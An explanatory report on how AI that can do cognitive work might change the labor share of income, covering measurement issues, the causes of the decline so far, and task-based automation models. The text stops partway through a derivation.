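# The labor share of income when AI makes cognitive work reproducible

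## What is the labor share, and how could cognitive work become capital?

The labor share of income is the fraction of an economy's output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which means productive things other than human work, such as machines, buildings, software and, in the simplest models, land. The split has been fairly steady. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of what growth models imply about AI, put the historical capital share in the developed world at about one third, which leaves about two thirds for labor.

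Artificial intelligence affects this split because an AI system is capital, whatever work it does. When a firm pays for bookkeeping software instead of a bookkeeper's hours, the payment goes to capital rather than labor. Firms have long made such substitutions without reducing the labor share much. But if AI systems could do most cognitive work, and firms could add more of them as readily as they add delivery vans, people would compete with something that factories can mass-produce. Economists' models of that case differ, especially in their predictions for wages.

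### What the statistics count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* sets out the official American method, which divides the compensation workers earn in a period by the output of the same period. Measuring both compensation and output involves choices. Compensation includes employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed, whose income combines pay for their work with a return on their own equipment. The Bureau's quarterly series assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees do. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, that assumption gave them more labor income than their entire income, which implied a negative return on their equipment.

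Output here means gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the materials and services they use up in producing it. Gross value added includes the cost of replacing worn-out capital, which nobody receives as income. Subtracting this depreciation gives a higher labor share. The choice between gross and net matters more than usual for AI because computer chips lose their value within a few years, and the gap between the two measures widens as an economy spends more on them.

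The Bureau also publishes a yearly series that measures labor's share of total labor and capital costs. It was 58.3 percent for private nonfarm business in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025). Every version counts a chief executive's salary and a cashier's wage in the same total, so none measures inequality among workers.

### Why wages follow the marginal product

Economic models start from a production function, Y = F(K, L), in which output Y depends on the quantities of capital K and labor L. The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more hour of work with capital unchanged. Suppose one more hour of work in a bakery yields bread worth $30, and bakers earn $20 an hour. The bakery and its rivals all gain by hiring, so they compete for bakers and push the wage up. Meanwhile, each added hour at the same ovens yields a little less bread. Hiring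 continues until the wage equals the value of the last hour worked. A bakery that then paid less would lose its bakers to competitors. Competition sets the rent on an oven in the same way, at the value of the oven's marginal product.

Most models add constant returns to scale: twice the capital and twice the labor give twice the output. It is then a theorem (Euler's) that these payments use up output exactly, with nothing left over:

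wage × L + rent × K = Y

The labor share is the first term divided by Y.

All of this assumes competition. A firm with few rivals can charge a markup, a price above the cost of producing one more unit, and the resulting profit is a return to neither labor nor capital. Growth models usually leave markups out.

### What more capital does to the split

When an economy gains capital but no workers, there are more machines to earn rent, but each machine earns less. Trammell illustrates this with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. To someone with two hands, a third hammer is worth less than the first two, while the hands become worth more when hammers are plentiful. Whether the owners of capital end up with a larger share of income depends on how fast the rent per machine falls as machines are added.

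The capital-labor elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is the percent by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. If σ is high, firms swap one for the other readily, and extra capital finds uses without much of a fall in its rent. The usual way to put σ into a model is the constant-elasticity (CES) production function:

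Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. Differentiating gives a wage of (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − ρ) and a rent of a(Y/K)^(1 − ρ). Multiply each by its quantity, divide one by the other, and output cancels:

capital income / labor income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The sign of the exponent determines how accumulating capital affects capital's share. If σ is below one, capital and labor are complements and the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital lowers capital's share. If σ is above one, they are substitutes and the share rises. If σ is exactly one, the exponent is zero, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^a L^(1 − a), and the shares stay constant as capital accumulates.

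In an economy with a capital share of one third, capital income is half of labor income. If capital per worker doubles, that ratio falls to one quarter, stays at one half, or rises to 0.63 in the three cases below, where the exponents are −1, 0 and 1/3.

| σ | Labor share after doubling | Output per worker | Wage | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | +20% | +44% | −28% |
| 1 | 67% | +26% | +26% | +26% |
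| 1.5 | 61% | +28% | +18% | +49% |

In the first row, capital owners' total income falls 28 percent even though they have twice as much capital. In the last row, the wage rises even though the labor share falls. A single doubling of capital doesn't change the labor share very much, but capital can keep doubling. After ten doublings, the labor share is about 17 percent at σ = 1.5 and above 99 percent at σ = 0.5.

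Labor's share has not risen to 99 percent in any real economy, although capital per worker has grown for centuries and most estimates put σ below one. The usual explanation is that technology makes each hour of work more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers, so the shares depend on the ratio of capital to *effective* labor. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of their survey, put the growth of this labor-augmenting technology at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If capital and effective labor grow at the same rate, the shares stay constant.

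### The capital-labor elasticity and the task elasticity

Much recent work on AI divides production into tasks, which introduces a second elasticity that is easy to confuse with σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a growth model to American data. In the model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within any one task, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. The task elasticity measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When it is below one, the economy needs every task, and limited output in one task keeps total output finite even if output in all the others is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call such a task a weak link.

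The two elasticities can be far apart. In a hypothetical law firm, each case takes ten hours of research and ten hours in court, and no amount of extra research makes up for a missing hour in court, so the task elasticity is zero. When research software becomes cheaper than a junior lawyer, the firm gives the research to the software, and its ratio of capital to labor jumps in response to the change in relative prices. An estimate of σ from that response would be well above zero, even though the tasks are as complementary as before.

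Jones and Tonetti derive the general relationship between the capital-labor elasticity and the task elasticity. The two are equal if the list of automated tasks is fixed. Once firms can revise the list, the capital-labor elasticity is larger, so an estimate of it gives only an upper bound on the task elasticity.

If software could also argue in court, capital could replace the lawyers completely, even though research would still do nothing for a case without a court appearance. Complementarity between tasks therefore guarantees labor a share only while people remain necessary for some task. Nor does the automation of one task mean that capital and labor have become substitutes overall. The notation can obscure the difference between substitution across tasks and substitution between capital and labor, because Jones and Tonetti use σ for the task elasticity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative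 AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does the same and sets it at 0.5.

Another difficulty with σ is that K adds together warehouses, trucks and chips. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that an economy-wide elasticity may therefore be a poor guide to how AI replaces labor inside a firm or an industry. Some models split up the inputs instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) combines physical capital, including computing hardware, with a cognitive input that either people or AI can supply. AI can then be a perfect substitute for human thinking while thinking and hardware remain complements.

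*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate stock of capital. In its model, better AI lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI exceeds a threshold well above standard estimates. This is only somewhat reassuring, because estimates from past automation describe machines that took over parts of jobs, whereas this report considers machines that could take over whole jobs.

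### Why labor could not be accumulated

A reproducible input is one that an economy can make out of its own output. For example, part of this year's steel and electricity goes into next year's machines, which help to make more steel. A fixed factor is an input whose supply cannot readily expand, such as land or some minerals. Human labor falls between the two. The population grows, but not in response to firms' demand for workers. A worker takes about two decades to raise, and higher incomes have not brought more births. Yango cites an American fertility rate of about 3.6 children per woman in 1960 and 1.62 in 2023. Schooling makes an hour of work more valuable, but it has to start again with each new person, and the number of hours a person can work is limited.

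So capital accumulated while labor did not. Trammell and Korinek argue that this is why inventors have found it more profitable to save labor than capital, because the scarcer input limits output. Land is scarce too, but for now natural resources limit output far less than labor does. They receive less than 5 percent of income, by the estimate Trammell and Korinek cite, and that share is not rising appreciably.

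AI labor, the work that AI systems do, would break the asymmetry because its quantity depends on compute, the computing power from chips, data centers and energy, and firms can order more compute. Yango reports Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while no human workforce has ever more than doubled in a year. However, spending is not the same as work done, and compute itself needs land, minerals and power.

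### What copying a worker means

Developers train an AI model by using large amounts of compute and skilled labor to set its internal numbers. They pay for this once. The trained model is a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. A second copy needs no further training, unlike a second radiologist, who needs as many years of medical school as the first.

An AI model needs compute to run. If training costs T and the developer runs enough copies to do the work of n people, the cost per worker-equivalent is T/n plus the running cost. If T is $1 billion, training adds $1 million per worker-equivalent when n is one thousand, but only $100 when n is ten million, at which point almost all of the cost is compute. Cognitive work could become reproducible capital in the sense that, past some scale, producing more of it requires only more chips and power.

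If competition drove the price of AI work down to its running cost, developers would not recover the training cost T. Either the price has to include a markup, or someone has to pay for training in another way. A buyer may therefore pay more for a copied worker than the compute costs, and the difference is income that the simple division between labor and capital doesn't account for.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, describes compute and robots as reproducible but still scarce, meaning that their price is above zero. A chip that is drafting contracts can't search for drugs or train the next model at the same time, so human work has value even where a machine could do it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model in which the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker eventually caps that worker's wage.

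If wages are capped, the labor share can fall toward zero, but wages can still be higher than today's. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, an identity that Korinek and colleagues use throughout their scenarios. If the labor share falls from 60 percent to 30 percent while output per worker doubles, the average wage stays the same. If output per worker more than doubles, the average wage rises. The path of wages in an economy where compute can do cognitive work therefore depends on whether and how far the labor share falls, and on whether output per worker grows fast enough to make up for it.

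## What has happened to the labor share so far, and why?

The labor share in the United States had already fallen a long way before AI could do much office work. Economists had not expected this. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes counted the stability of labor's share among the best-established facts in economic statistics, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor put it first on his list of regularities about growth. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), who cite both men in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, report that more than 12,000 books, articles and papers on the decline appeared in a single decade. They conclude that nobody understands its cause well.

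### The official series

The most commonly quoted measure of the labor share covers the American nonfarm business sector. It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest value since the series began in 1947, according to the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The peak was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to the chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Most of the fall has come since the first quarter of 2000, when the share was still 63.9 percent, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

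| Period | Labor share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| 1960, fourth quarter | 66.2% |
| 2000, first quarter | 63.9% |
| 2017, average | 56.5% |
| 2024, average | 54.5% |
| 2025, average | 54.2% |
| 2026, third quarter | 52.7% |

The annual averages are calculated from indexes the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026. The labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price, so dividing the unit labor cost index by the price index shows how the share changed over time. The published labor share for the third quarter is used to set the level.

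The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures for the latest quarters, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between one quarter and the next means little. In June 2026 it put the labor share for the first quarter at 53.7 percent. In September it put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, then the record low. In November, after an annual revision, it put the third quarter at 53.0 percent and called that the record low, so the revision must have raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0. A month later it lowered the third-quarter figure to 52.7 percent.

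Sudden price changes also move the labor share. In the second quarter of 2026, output prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent while labor costs per unit rose at about 1 percent, enough to lower the share by about 0.8 percentage points in three months. Fortune (2026) describes the inflation that spring and summer as driven by oil.

The series covers only one sector, which produces about 76 percent of GDP and excludes government, nonprofit institutions, farms and households, including owner-occupied housing. Press reports often misdescribe it. Popular Information calls it a share of GDP, while Phillips's headline and CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* call it a share of national income. A separate Commerce Department measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, so it measures a different quantity. It fell to 49.6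 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

### How much of the fall is measurement?

Some of the fall comes from the Bureau's assumption that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. Suppose an accountant with her own practice earns $100 an hour while the average employee earns $40. The Bureau counts the other $60 as capital income, although her clients are paying mainly for her work. If incomes like hers grow faster than employees' pay, the measured labor share falls.

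*The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the published decline up to then to this method. The distortion seems to have grown. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a critique by DiSalvo and York from the Tax Foundation think tank, estimates that the Bureau's method assigned less than a fifth of such income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today.

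The gap between the gross and net measures has widened as firms have moved toward computers and software, but this matters more for comparisons with the distant past than for the recent fall. Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation in a 2015 study and found that labor's share of net income in nonfinancial corporations was within its historical range, according to Grossman and Oberfield's summary. The net share rose between 1940 and 1980, so its later fall returned it to earlier levels. But from the 1980s to the 2010s, the net and gross shares both fell by 6 to 7 points.

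DiSalvo and York extend the net calculation to the whole private economy and to 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of that year. Nearly 17 cents replaced worn-out capital, and almost 10 cents went to taxes on production and corporate income. Employees received 68.3 percent of what remained after depreciation and those taxes, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. They call this rise and fall a round trip and reject claims that the labor share is at a record low.

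Their figures also support a more pessimistic reading. In the late 1940s, owners of unincorporated businesses, many of them farmers, received another 18 percent of net income, but they receive only about 9 percent today. DiSalvo and York think most of this income is pay for work. If all of it counts as labor income, labor's share of net income was about 87 percent in the late 1940s, 83 percent in 2000 and 77 percent in 2026. By this measure, labor's share is about 10 points below its late-1940s level rather than back where it started, and more than half of the fall has come since 2000.

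Housing affects the whole-economy measures but not the Bureau's series. National accountants credit homeowners with the rent they would pay for their own homes and count it as capital income. Rognlie objects that most of this return goes to people who also work for a living. The return has been growing quickly. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the think tank ITIF, reports that rental income rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent.

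The largest claim about measurement concerns software and research, which American statisticians used to treat as supplies that a firm uses up within the year and now treat as investment. Take a drug company that sells $100 million of drugs and pays $60 million in wages, $20 million of it to researchers. Under the old rule, its output is $100 million and its labor share is 60 percent. The new rule counts the research as another $20 million of output, which lowers the labor share to 50 percent even though nobody's pay has changed. The gap between the two methods widens as research becomes a larger part of the economy, and spending on AI models widens it further to the extent that statisticians class that spending as software or research.

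Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that this change explains the whole observed decline in the American labor share. An earlier draft limits the claim to "a purely accounting sense". The income a patent earns usually goes to the firm's owners, and that income existed under the old rule too. The finding therefore shows where the decline arises in the accounts, but not that it is an illusion.

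Grossman and Oberfield review all of these disputes and still find a fair amount of agreement that the American labor share is, on any measure, well below its 1970s and 1980s level. That seems right, though the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure.

### Other countries

The labor share appears to have fallen in many countries, not only the United States. NBER's *Trends in Factor Shares*, in which the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman summarize their own research, reports declines since the early 1980s in seven of the world's eight largest economies. It also reports declines in every Scandinavian country and in China, India and Mexico. Grossman and Oberfield cite the pair's estimate that the global labor share has fallen by roughly 5 percentage points since 1975.

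Other economists dispute the international decline. Karabarbounis and Neiman prefer data on corporations, which avoid the problem of dividing self-employment income between labor and capital, but Gutiérrez and Piton point out that some countries include housing in their corporate accounts and the United States does not. Bridgman finds that the net labor share has not fallen in some advanced economies. To the extent that the international decline is real, it counts against explanations that depend on American law or politics.

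### The rival explanations

Most of the studies that follow appear in Grossman and Oberfield's review, which is skeptical of nearly all of them.

Automation is the explanation closest to the worry about AI, and much of the evidence concerns industrial robots. Dauth and co-authors compared local labor markets in Germany and found that the labor share fell in those more exposed to robots, relative to the rest, although total employment there did not fall. Humlum found that Danish firms paid more in total wages after adopting robots, but their sales grew faster than their wage payments.

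Such comparisons are hard to extend to the whole economy. Autor and Salomons studied industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that labor's share fell most where productivity grew fastest. Adding up the effects, they attributed to automation a fall of about 7 percentage points from an initial 67 percent. But suppose a new technology lets each worker do the work of two, and that capital and labor are complements. A firm that adopts it while paying the going wage will spend a smaller part of its revenue on labor. When every firm adopts it, they compete for workers, and in the long run, once capital has adjusted, the wage doubles and labor's share returns to its original level. A comparison between industries doesn't capture this second step because wages rise in all of them.

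Grossman and Oberfield calculate what Autor and Salomons would have found if all technical progress had been of a kind that leaves the national labor share unchanged. With a capital-labor elasticity and a labor share both near 0.65, the predicted coefficient of the labor share on productivity growth is (0.65 − 1)/0.65, or −0.54. Autor and Salomons estimated −0.58, which is almost the same. This removes much of the support for a large effect of automation on the labor share, though it doesn't prove that there was no effect.

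Karabarbounis and Neiman propose a different technological cause, the falling price of capital goods. The price of investment goods fell by about 25 percent worldwide relative to other prices, and labor shares fell more in countries where this price fell further. They estimate that cheaper investment goods account for half of the global decline in the labor share. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, but most estimates are below one. The timing is also a problem, because capital goods were already getting cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. Glover and Short found no correlation between investment prices and labor shares when they selected the data differently.

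Autor, Dorn and co-authors look instead at "superstar" firms, the few very productive companies that have come to dominate many industries. These firms pay a smaller part of their revenue in wages, so the aggregate labor share falls as they grow, even if no individual firm's labor share changes. Industries where sales became more concentrated had larger falls in the labor share, along with faster productivity growth and more patents.

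Kehrig and Vincent complicate this account with data on American factories from 1967 to 2012. The labor share at the median factory rose, but the aggregate fell because some factories grew while their own labor shares dropped. Moving production to factories where labor's share was already low would not have been enough. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes the fall in wages as a share of output mainly to changes within industries. Shifts between industries contributed little or nothing in each of three periods since 1999.

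Large firms may also have gained power over prices. For a firm that maximizes profit,

labor share = (percent rise in output from 1 percent more labor) / markup

so a higher markup means a lower labor share if technology stays the same. De Loecker and co-authors estimate that the average American firm charged 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 and 61 percent above it in 2016. This proves too much. With nothing else changing, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 cuts the labor share by a quarter, from 63 percent to about 47, and the actual figure for 2017 was 56.5. Traina finds a much smaller rise in markups after counting marketing and management among a firm's variable costs.

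Barkai reaches a similar conclusion to De Loecker's using a different method. He estimates what capital should earn, given interest rates, and counts the income left after wages and that return as pure profit. By this measure, profit's share of gross value added rose 13.5 percentage points between 1984 and 2014. But interest rates were unusually high around 1984. Karabarbounis and Neiman note that for the years before rates spiked in the late 1970s, the same kind of calculation gives a higher profit share than today's, and labor's share was also high then.

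Elsby and colleagues consider trade the most likely cause, and find only weak support for capital substitution and the decline of unions. Between 1993 and 2010, labor share fell more in American industries that were more exposed to imports, which is consistent with firms moving their labor-intensive work abroad. However, Autor, Dorn and co-authors found that it fell no more in the manufacturing industries that faced the most new competition from China than in others. Labor share also fell in China, India and Mexico, although a simple version of the trade explanation predicts that it should rise in the countries that received the work. Those declines are not decisive evidence against it, because work that is labor-intensive by American standards may use a lot of capital by Indian standards.

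The last main explanation is that workers lost bargaining power. Union members made up about a third of the American private-sector labor force in the 1950s and only 6 percent by 2019. Farber and co-authors found that states with more union members had higher labor shares. The relationship held when they tested whether it was causal, using the 1935 law that protected union organizing and the wartime board that promoted unions at defense contractors. But the national timing fits poorly, because union membership fell steeply from the mid-1970s, a quarter of a century before the sharp fall in the Bureau's series. Labor shares also fell in Scandinavia, where unions have traditionally been strong. Several studies find that local labor markets have become less concentrated over the last few decades, which would tend to weaken employers' power to hold wages down.

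### Why the explanations do not add up

Estimates of how much each proposed cause contributed to the labor share's decline add up to far more than 100 percent. Koh and colleagues attribute the entire decline to accounting, while Barkai attributes most of it to rising concentration. Glover and Short attribute 59 percent of the American decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, theorizing that older workers change jobs less readily and so capture less of what they produce. These studies cover different periods and use different measures, so their estimates shouldn't be strictly summed, but Grossman and Oberfield judge that the literature as a whole explains the decline three or four times over.

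Estimates of what reduced the labor share overlap partly because many of the causes are stages of the same process. Suppose cheaper computing helps big retailers more than small ones. The big retailers automate their warehouses, gain market share, raise their markups and face weaker unions. Four researchers could each measure one of these changes correctly and attribute the same one-point fall in the labor share to it. Grossman and Oberfield therefore reject the choice between technology and market power as explanations, since technology may have created the market power.

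They also suspect publication bias. Economists trying to explain a decline have little reason to study forces that raise the labor share, such as new kinds of work for people. If economists measure only the forces that lower it, their combined estimates will explain a larger decline than actually occurred.

In the simple forms of these explanations, the fall in capital prices and the decline of unions cannot both have lowered the labor share. Cheaper capital lowers it only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. Higher union wages raise it only if that elasticity is below one, at least where firms can choose how many people to employ. If the elasticity is above one, firms respond to higher wages by replacing so many workers that labor's income falls relative to capital's.

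### What the record can say about AI

AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The labor share has fallen 11.2 points since 2000, and 9.4 of those points were lost by 2024 (annual average), before AI agents could do long stretches of office work. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, describes labor's share of American income in 2022 as the lowest since the Great Depression, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. The New York Fed economists find that the decline since the pandemic resembles those of earlier business cycles. AI could have played a larger part in the 1.8-point fall since 2024, but we cannot tell from the aggregate series alone, because falls of that size have happened without AI.

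Grossman and Oberfield think the labor share is unlikely to keep falling, because some force kept it stable for more than a century. That force may be the direction of invention. When labor takes an unusually large part of costs, firms gain most from inventions that make each worker more productive. As long as capital and labor are complements, these inventions make labor less scarce and lower its share. Likewise, when capital's share is unusually high, firms gain most from inventions that make capital more productive, and these lower capital's share. If AI made capital and labor substitutes, inventions aimed at capital would instead raise capital's share further, and the past century's stability would be a poor guide to the future.

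## How does automating some tasks change wages and the labor share?

The self-correcting force that Grossman and Oberfield describe works through inventions that make workers or machines more productive at what they already do. Automation instead lets machines do tasks that only people could do before. The CES function cannot represent this as long as a, the weight of capital, stays fixed. Many economists therefore use a task model, in which capital's weight grows as machines take over more tasks.

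In a task model, firms produce output by combining many tasks, and they assign each task to labor or capital, whichever costs less. An insurance company, for example, must read claims, inspect damage, negotiate with customers and issue payments. Suppose only clerks can read claims at first. Once software can do it for less, the company moves that task from labor to capital and doesn't reassign the others.

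According to *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018), David Champernowne published the first such model in 1961. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) made the idea part of a theory of growth in which firms automate only where wages are high enough. Software that costs $12 for each hour of work it replaces is worth buying where clerks earn $20 an hour, but not where they earn $8. New machines therefore spread only in highly productive countries and widen those countries' lead over the rest. Automation in those countries also gives workers in the remaining tasks more capital to work with. This raises their marginal product and their wage, and the higher wage makes the next machine worth buying.

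Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that the 1998 model implies labor's share of output goes to zero in the long run. To fit a century in which the share stayed near two thirds, the model needs something to offset automation.

### Displacement and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), separate two effects of automation on the demand for labor. In the displacement effect, workers lose the task, and money that used to pay the insurer's clerks now pays for software. In the productivity effect, insurance becomes cheaper to provide, so the company sells more of it and its customers have more to spend on other things, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

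The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, so when automation lowers the labor share, the wage rises only if output per worker grows enough to make up for it. Suppose people do 60 percent of all tasks and the task elasticity is one, so the labor share is also 60 percent. If machines take over another 3 percent of all tasks, the labor share falls to 57 percent. With the numbers of workers and machines fixed, output then has to rise by more than 5 percent to keep the wage from falling.

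Whether automation raises or lowers the wage depends on how much cheaper the machines are than people. If they do the work for 30 percent less, output rises by about 0.9 percent and the wage falls by about 4 percent. If they do it for 90 percent less, firms do far more of those tasks, output rises by about 7 percent, and the wage rises by 1 to 2 percent.

Automation may therefore harm workers as a whole more when it saves little money than when it saves a lot. A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as a much cheaper machine would, but it creates little new demand for labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies", and Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, applies the term wherever the cost savings are small.

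The average wage can fall in this example because the number of machines is fixed. If firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost, the savings go to workers as a group. Workers whose tasks were automated can still lose, especially if they can't move to tasks that machines don't do. Those who do move lower the pay of workers whose own tasks weren't automated. For example, clerks who used to read claims apply for jobs in payroll and scheduling, where they compete with the clerks already there. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) call these ripple effects in *Tasks at work*.

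### Why the elasticity does not decide the matter

Restrepo gives a formula for what automation does to the labor share of a firm that adopts it, relative to firms that don't. Let d be the fraction of the firm's human tasks that it automates, s its labor share, π the proportional saving on each of those tasks and λ the task elasticity. For small changes,

proportional change in labor share = −d + (1 − λ) × s × d × π

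The term −d is displacement, and the other term reflects the lower price of the automated tasks. If tasks are complements (λ below one), cheaper tasks take up a smaller part of the firm's costs and leave a larger part for people, but this only partly offsets displacement. For example, if a firm with a labor share of 60 percent automates a tenth of its human tasks at a saving of 30 percent, and λ is 0.5, displacement lowers the share by 10 percent and the price effect restores 0.9 percent, leaving a labor share of about 54.5 percent.

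Restrepo shows that displacement dominates at every value of λ, whether the capital-labor elasticity is above or below one. This matters for the dispute over the falling labor share. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation, cheaper capital goods lower the share only if that elasticity is above one. Automation can lower the share without this condition because it changes which tasks capital can do, while the elasticity describes how firms respond to prices.

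Acemoglu and Restrepo write that automation always reduces the labor share in value added, which is true in a model with a single industry. In an economy with many industries, automation also raises wages generally and moves activity between firms. In his review, Restrepo finds it harder to tell whether the total effect on a whole country's labor share is positive or negative. Grossman and Oberfield object that comparisons between industries miss the general rise in wages, and their objection therefore applies to the theory as well as to the data.

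Other improvements affect wages differently. Acemoglu and colleagues take the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. If customers want only slightly more holes when holes get cheaper, firms need fewer hours of drilling, and the drillers' wage can fall. But improving a machine that already does a task always raises wages, because it displaces nobody. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", as if that guaranteed higher pay. Their objection seems right, and it applies to AI tools that speed up one part of a job.

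### New tasks for people

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines offsets automation. An insurer that automates claim-reading, for example, may start to employ people to investigate the claims its software marks as suspicious. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, it always raises both labor demand and the labor share.

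Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, propose a mechanism that could make new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which reduces the reward for inventing labor-saving machines and increases the reward for inventing tasks that use people. Research then shifts toward new tasks until the two kinds of invention advance at the same rate. But if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, this balance does not exist, and machines eventually do every task in the model. Cheap AI labor would push an economy toward that outcome.

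Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks to Zeira's original model, and in their version the labor share settles at a positive level. They get this result by assuming that each further task takes more capital to automate than the one before, and that costs rise fast enough to keep capital's share from ever reaching 100 percent. They acknowledge that this is "actually an assumption on the future". It fits the past, but their model can't be evidence that the labor share will stay positive if the next task is no harder for machines to take over than the last.

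Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimate how strong the two effects have been in American industries. They take the change in each industry's labor share and subtract the part that changes in wages and capital costs would explain. They count the remainder as displacement if it is negative and as reinstatement if it is positive.

| Period | Displacement, effect on labor demand per year | Reinstatement, effect on labor demand per year |
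|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

In the forty years before 1987, new tasks replaced almost all the demand for labor that automation removed, but after 1987 they replaced half. Displacement sped up most in manufacturing. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it added less demand for labor to offset the losses.

These estimates depend heavily on the method of subtraction. If an industry's labor share fell because its firms raised their markups, the method counts the fall as displacement. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same few years, the method captures only the difference, so both effects may have been larger than the table suggests. The estimates are stronger evidence that the balance shifted against labor than that automation caused the shift.

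Acemoglu and colleagues have since measured automation and new tasks more directly. They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and follow them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative wage rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in wages between groups. Proxies for technology that simply makes skilled workers more productive, the main focus of earlier research on inequality, account for at most a few percentage points.

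These wage figures all compare one group with another, so they leave out the productivity effect, which raises wages in every group at once. They are strong evidence that displacement occurs and that new tasks help those who get them, but they cannot establish whether automation raised or lowered the average wage.

### When machines can do most tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the task model to study an economy close to full automation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below some level of complexity, which rises over time, and Φ is the fraction of tasks below that level. People can do all tasks, and the units are such that one unit of capital does as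 much of an automated task as one unit of labor.

In the static version, the quantities of capital K and labor L are fixed. While labor is scarce, people work only on tasks that machines can't do. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each of the others gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. With a task elasticity of 0.5 and overall productivity of 1, output is the harmonic mean of these quantities across all tasks, a kind of average in which the scarcest tasks count most:

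Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If K and L are both 1, as in Korinek and Suh's first numerical case, then

wage = (1 − Φ)² / [Φ² + (1 − Φ)²]²

labor share = (1 − Φ)² / [Φ² + (1 − Φ)²]

| Tasks automated (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 99% |
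| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.09 | 94% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

As more tasks are automated, the labor share falls from the start, but the wage rises by almost half, peaks just before 30 percent automation, and then loses the whole gain. When 10 percent of tasks are automated, each automated task has 10 units of capital, while each human task has only 1.1 units of labor. Automating one more task frees people for work that is in very short supply, so output rises a great deal. At 40 percent, each automated task has 2.5 units of capital and each human task has 1.7 units of labor. Automating another task then adds little to output, and the people it displaces crowd into fewer remaining tasks. The productivity effect shrinks as the displacement effect grows.

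At 50 percent, every task has two units of work, whether people or machines do it. In general, this point comes when

Φ = K / (K + L)

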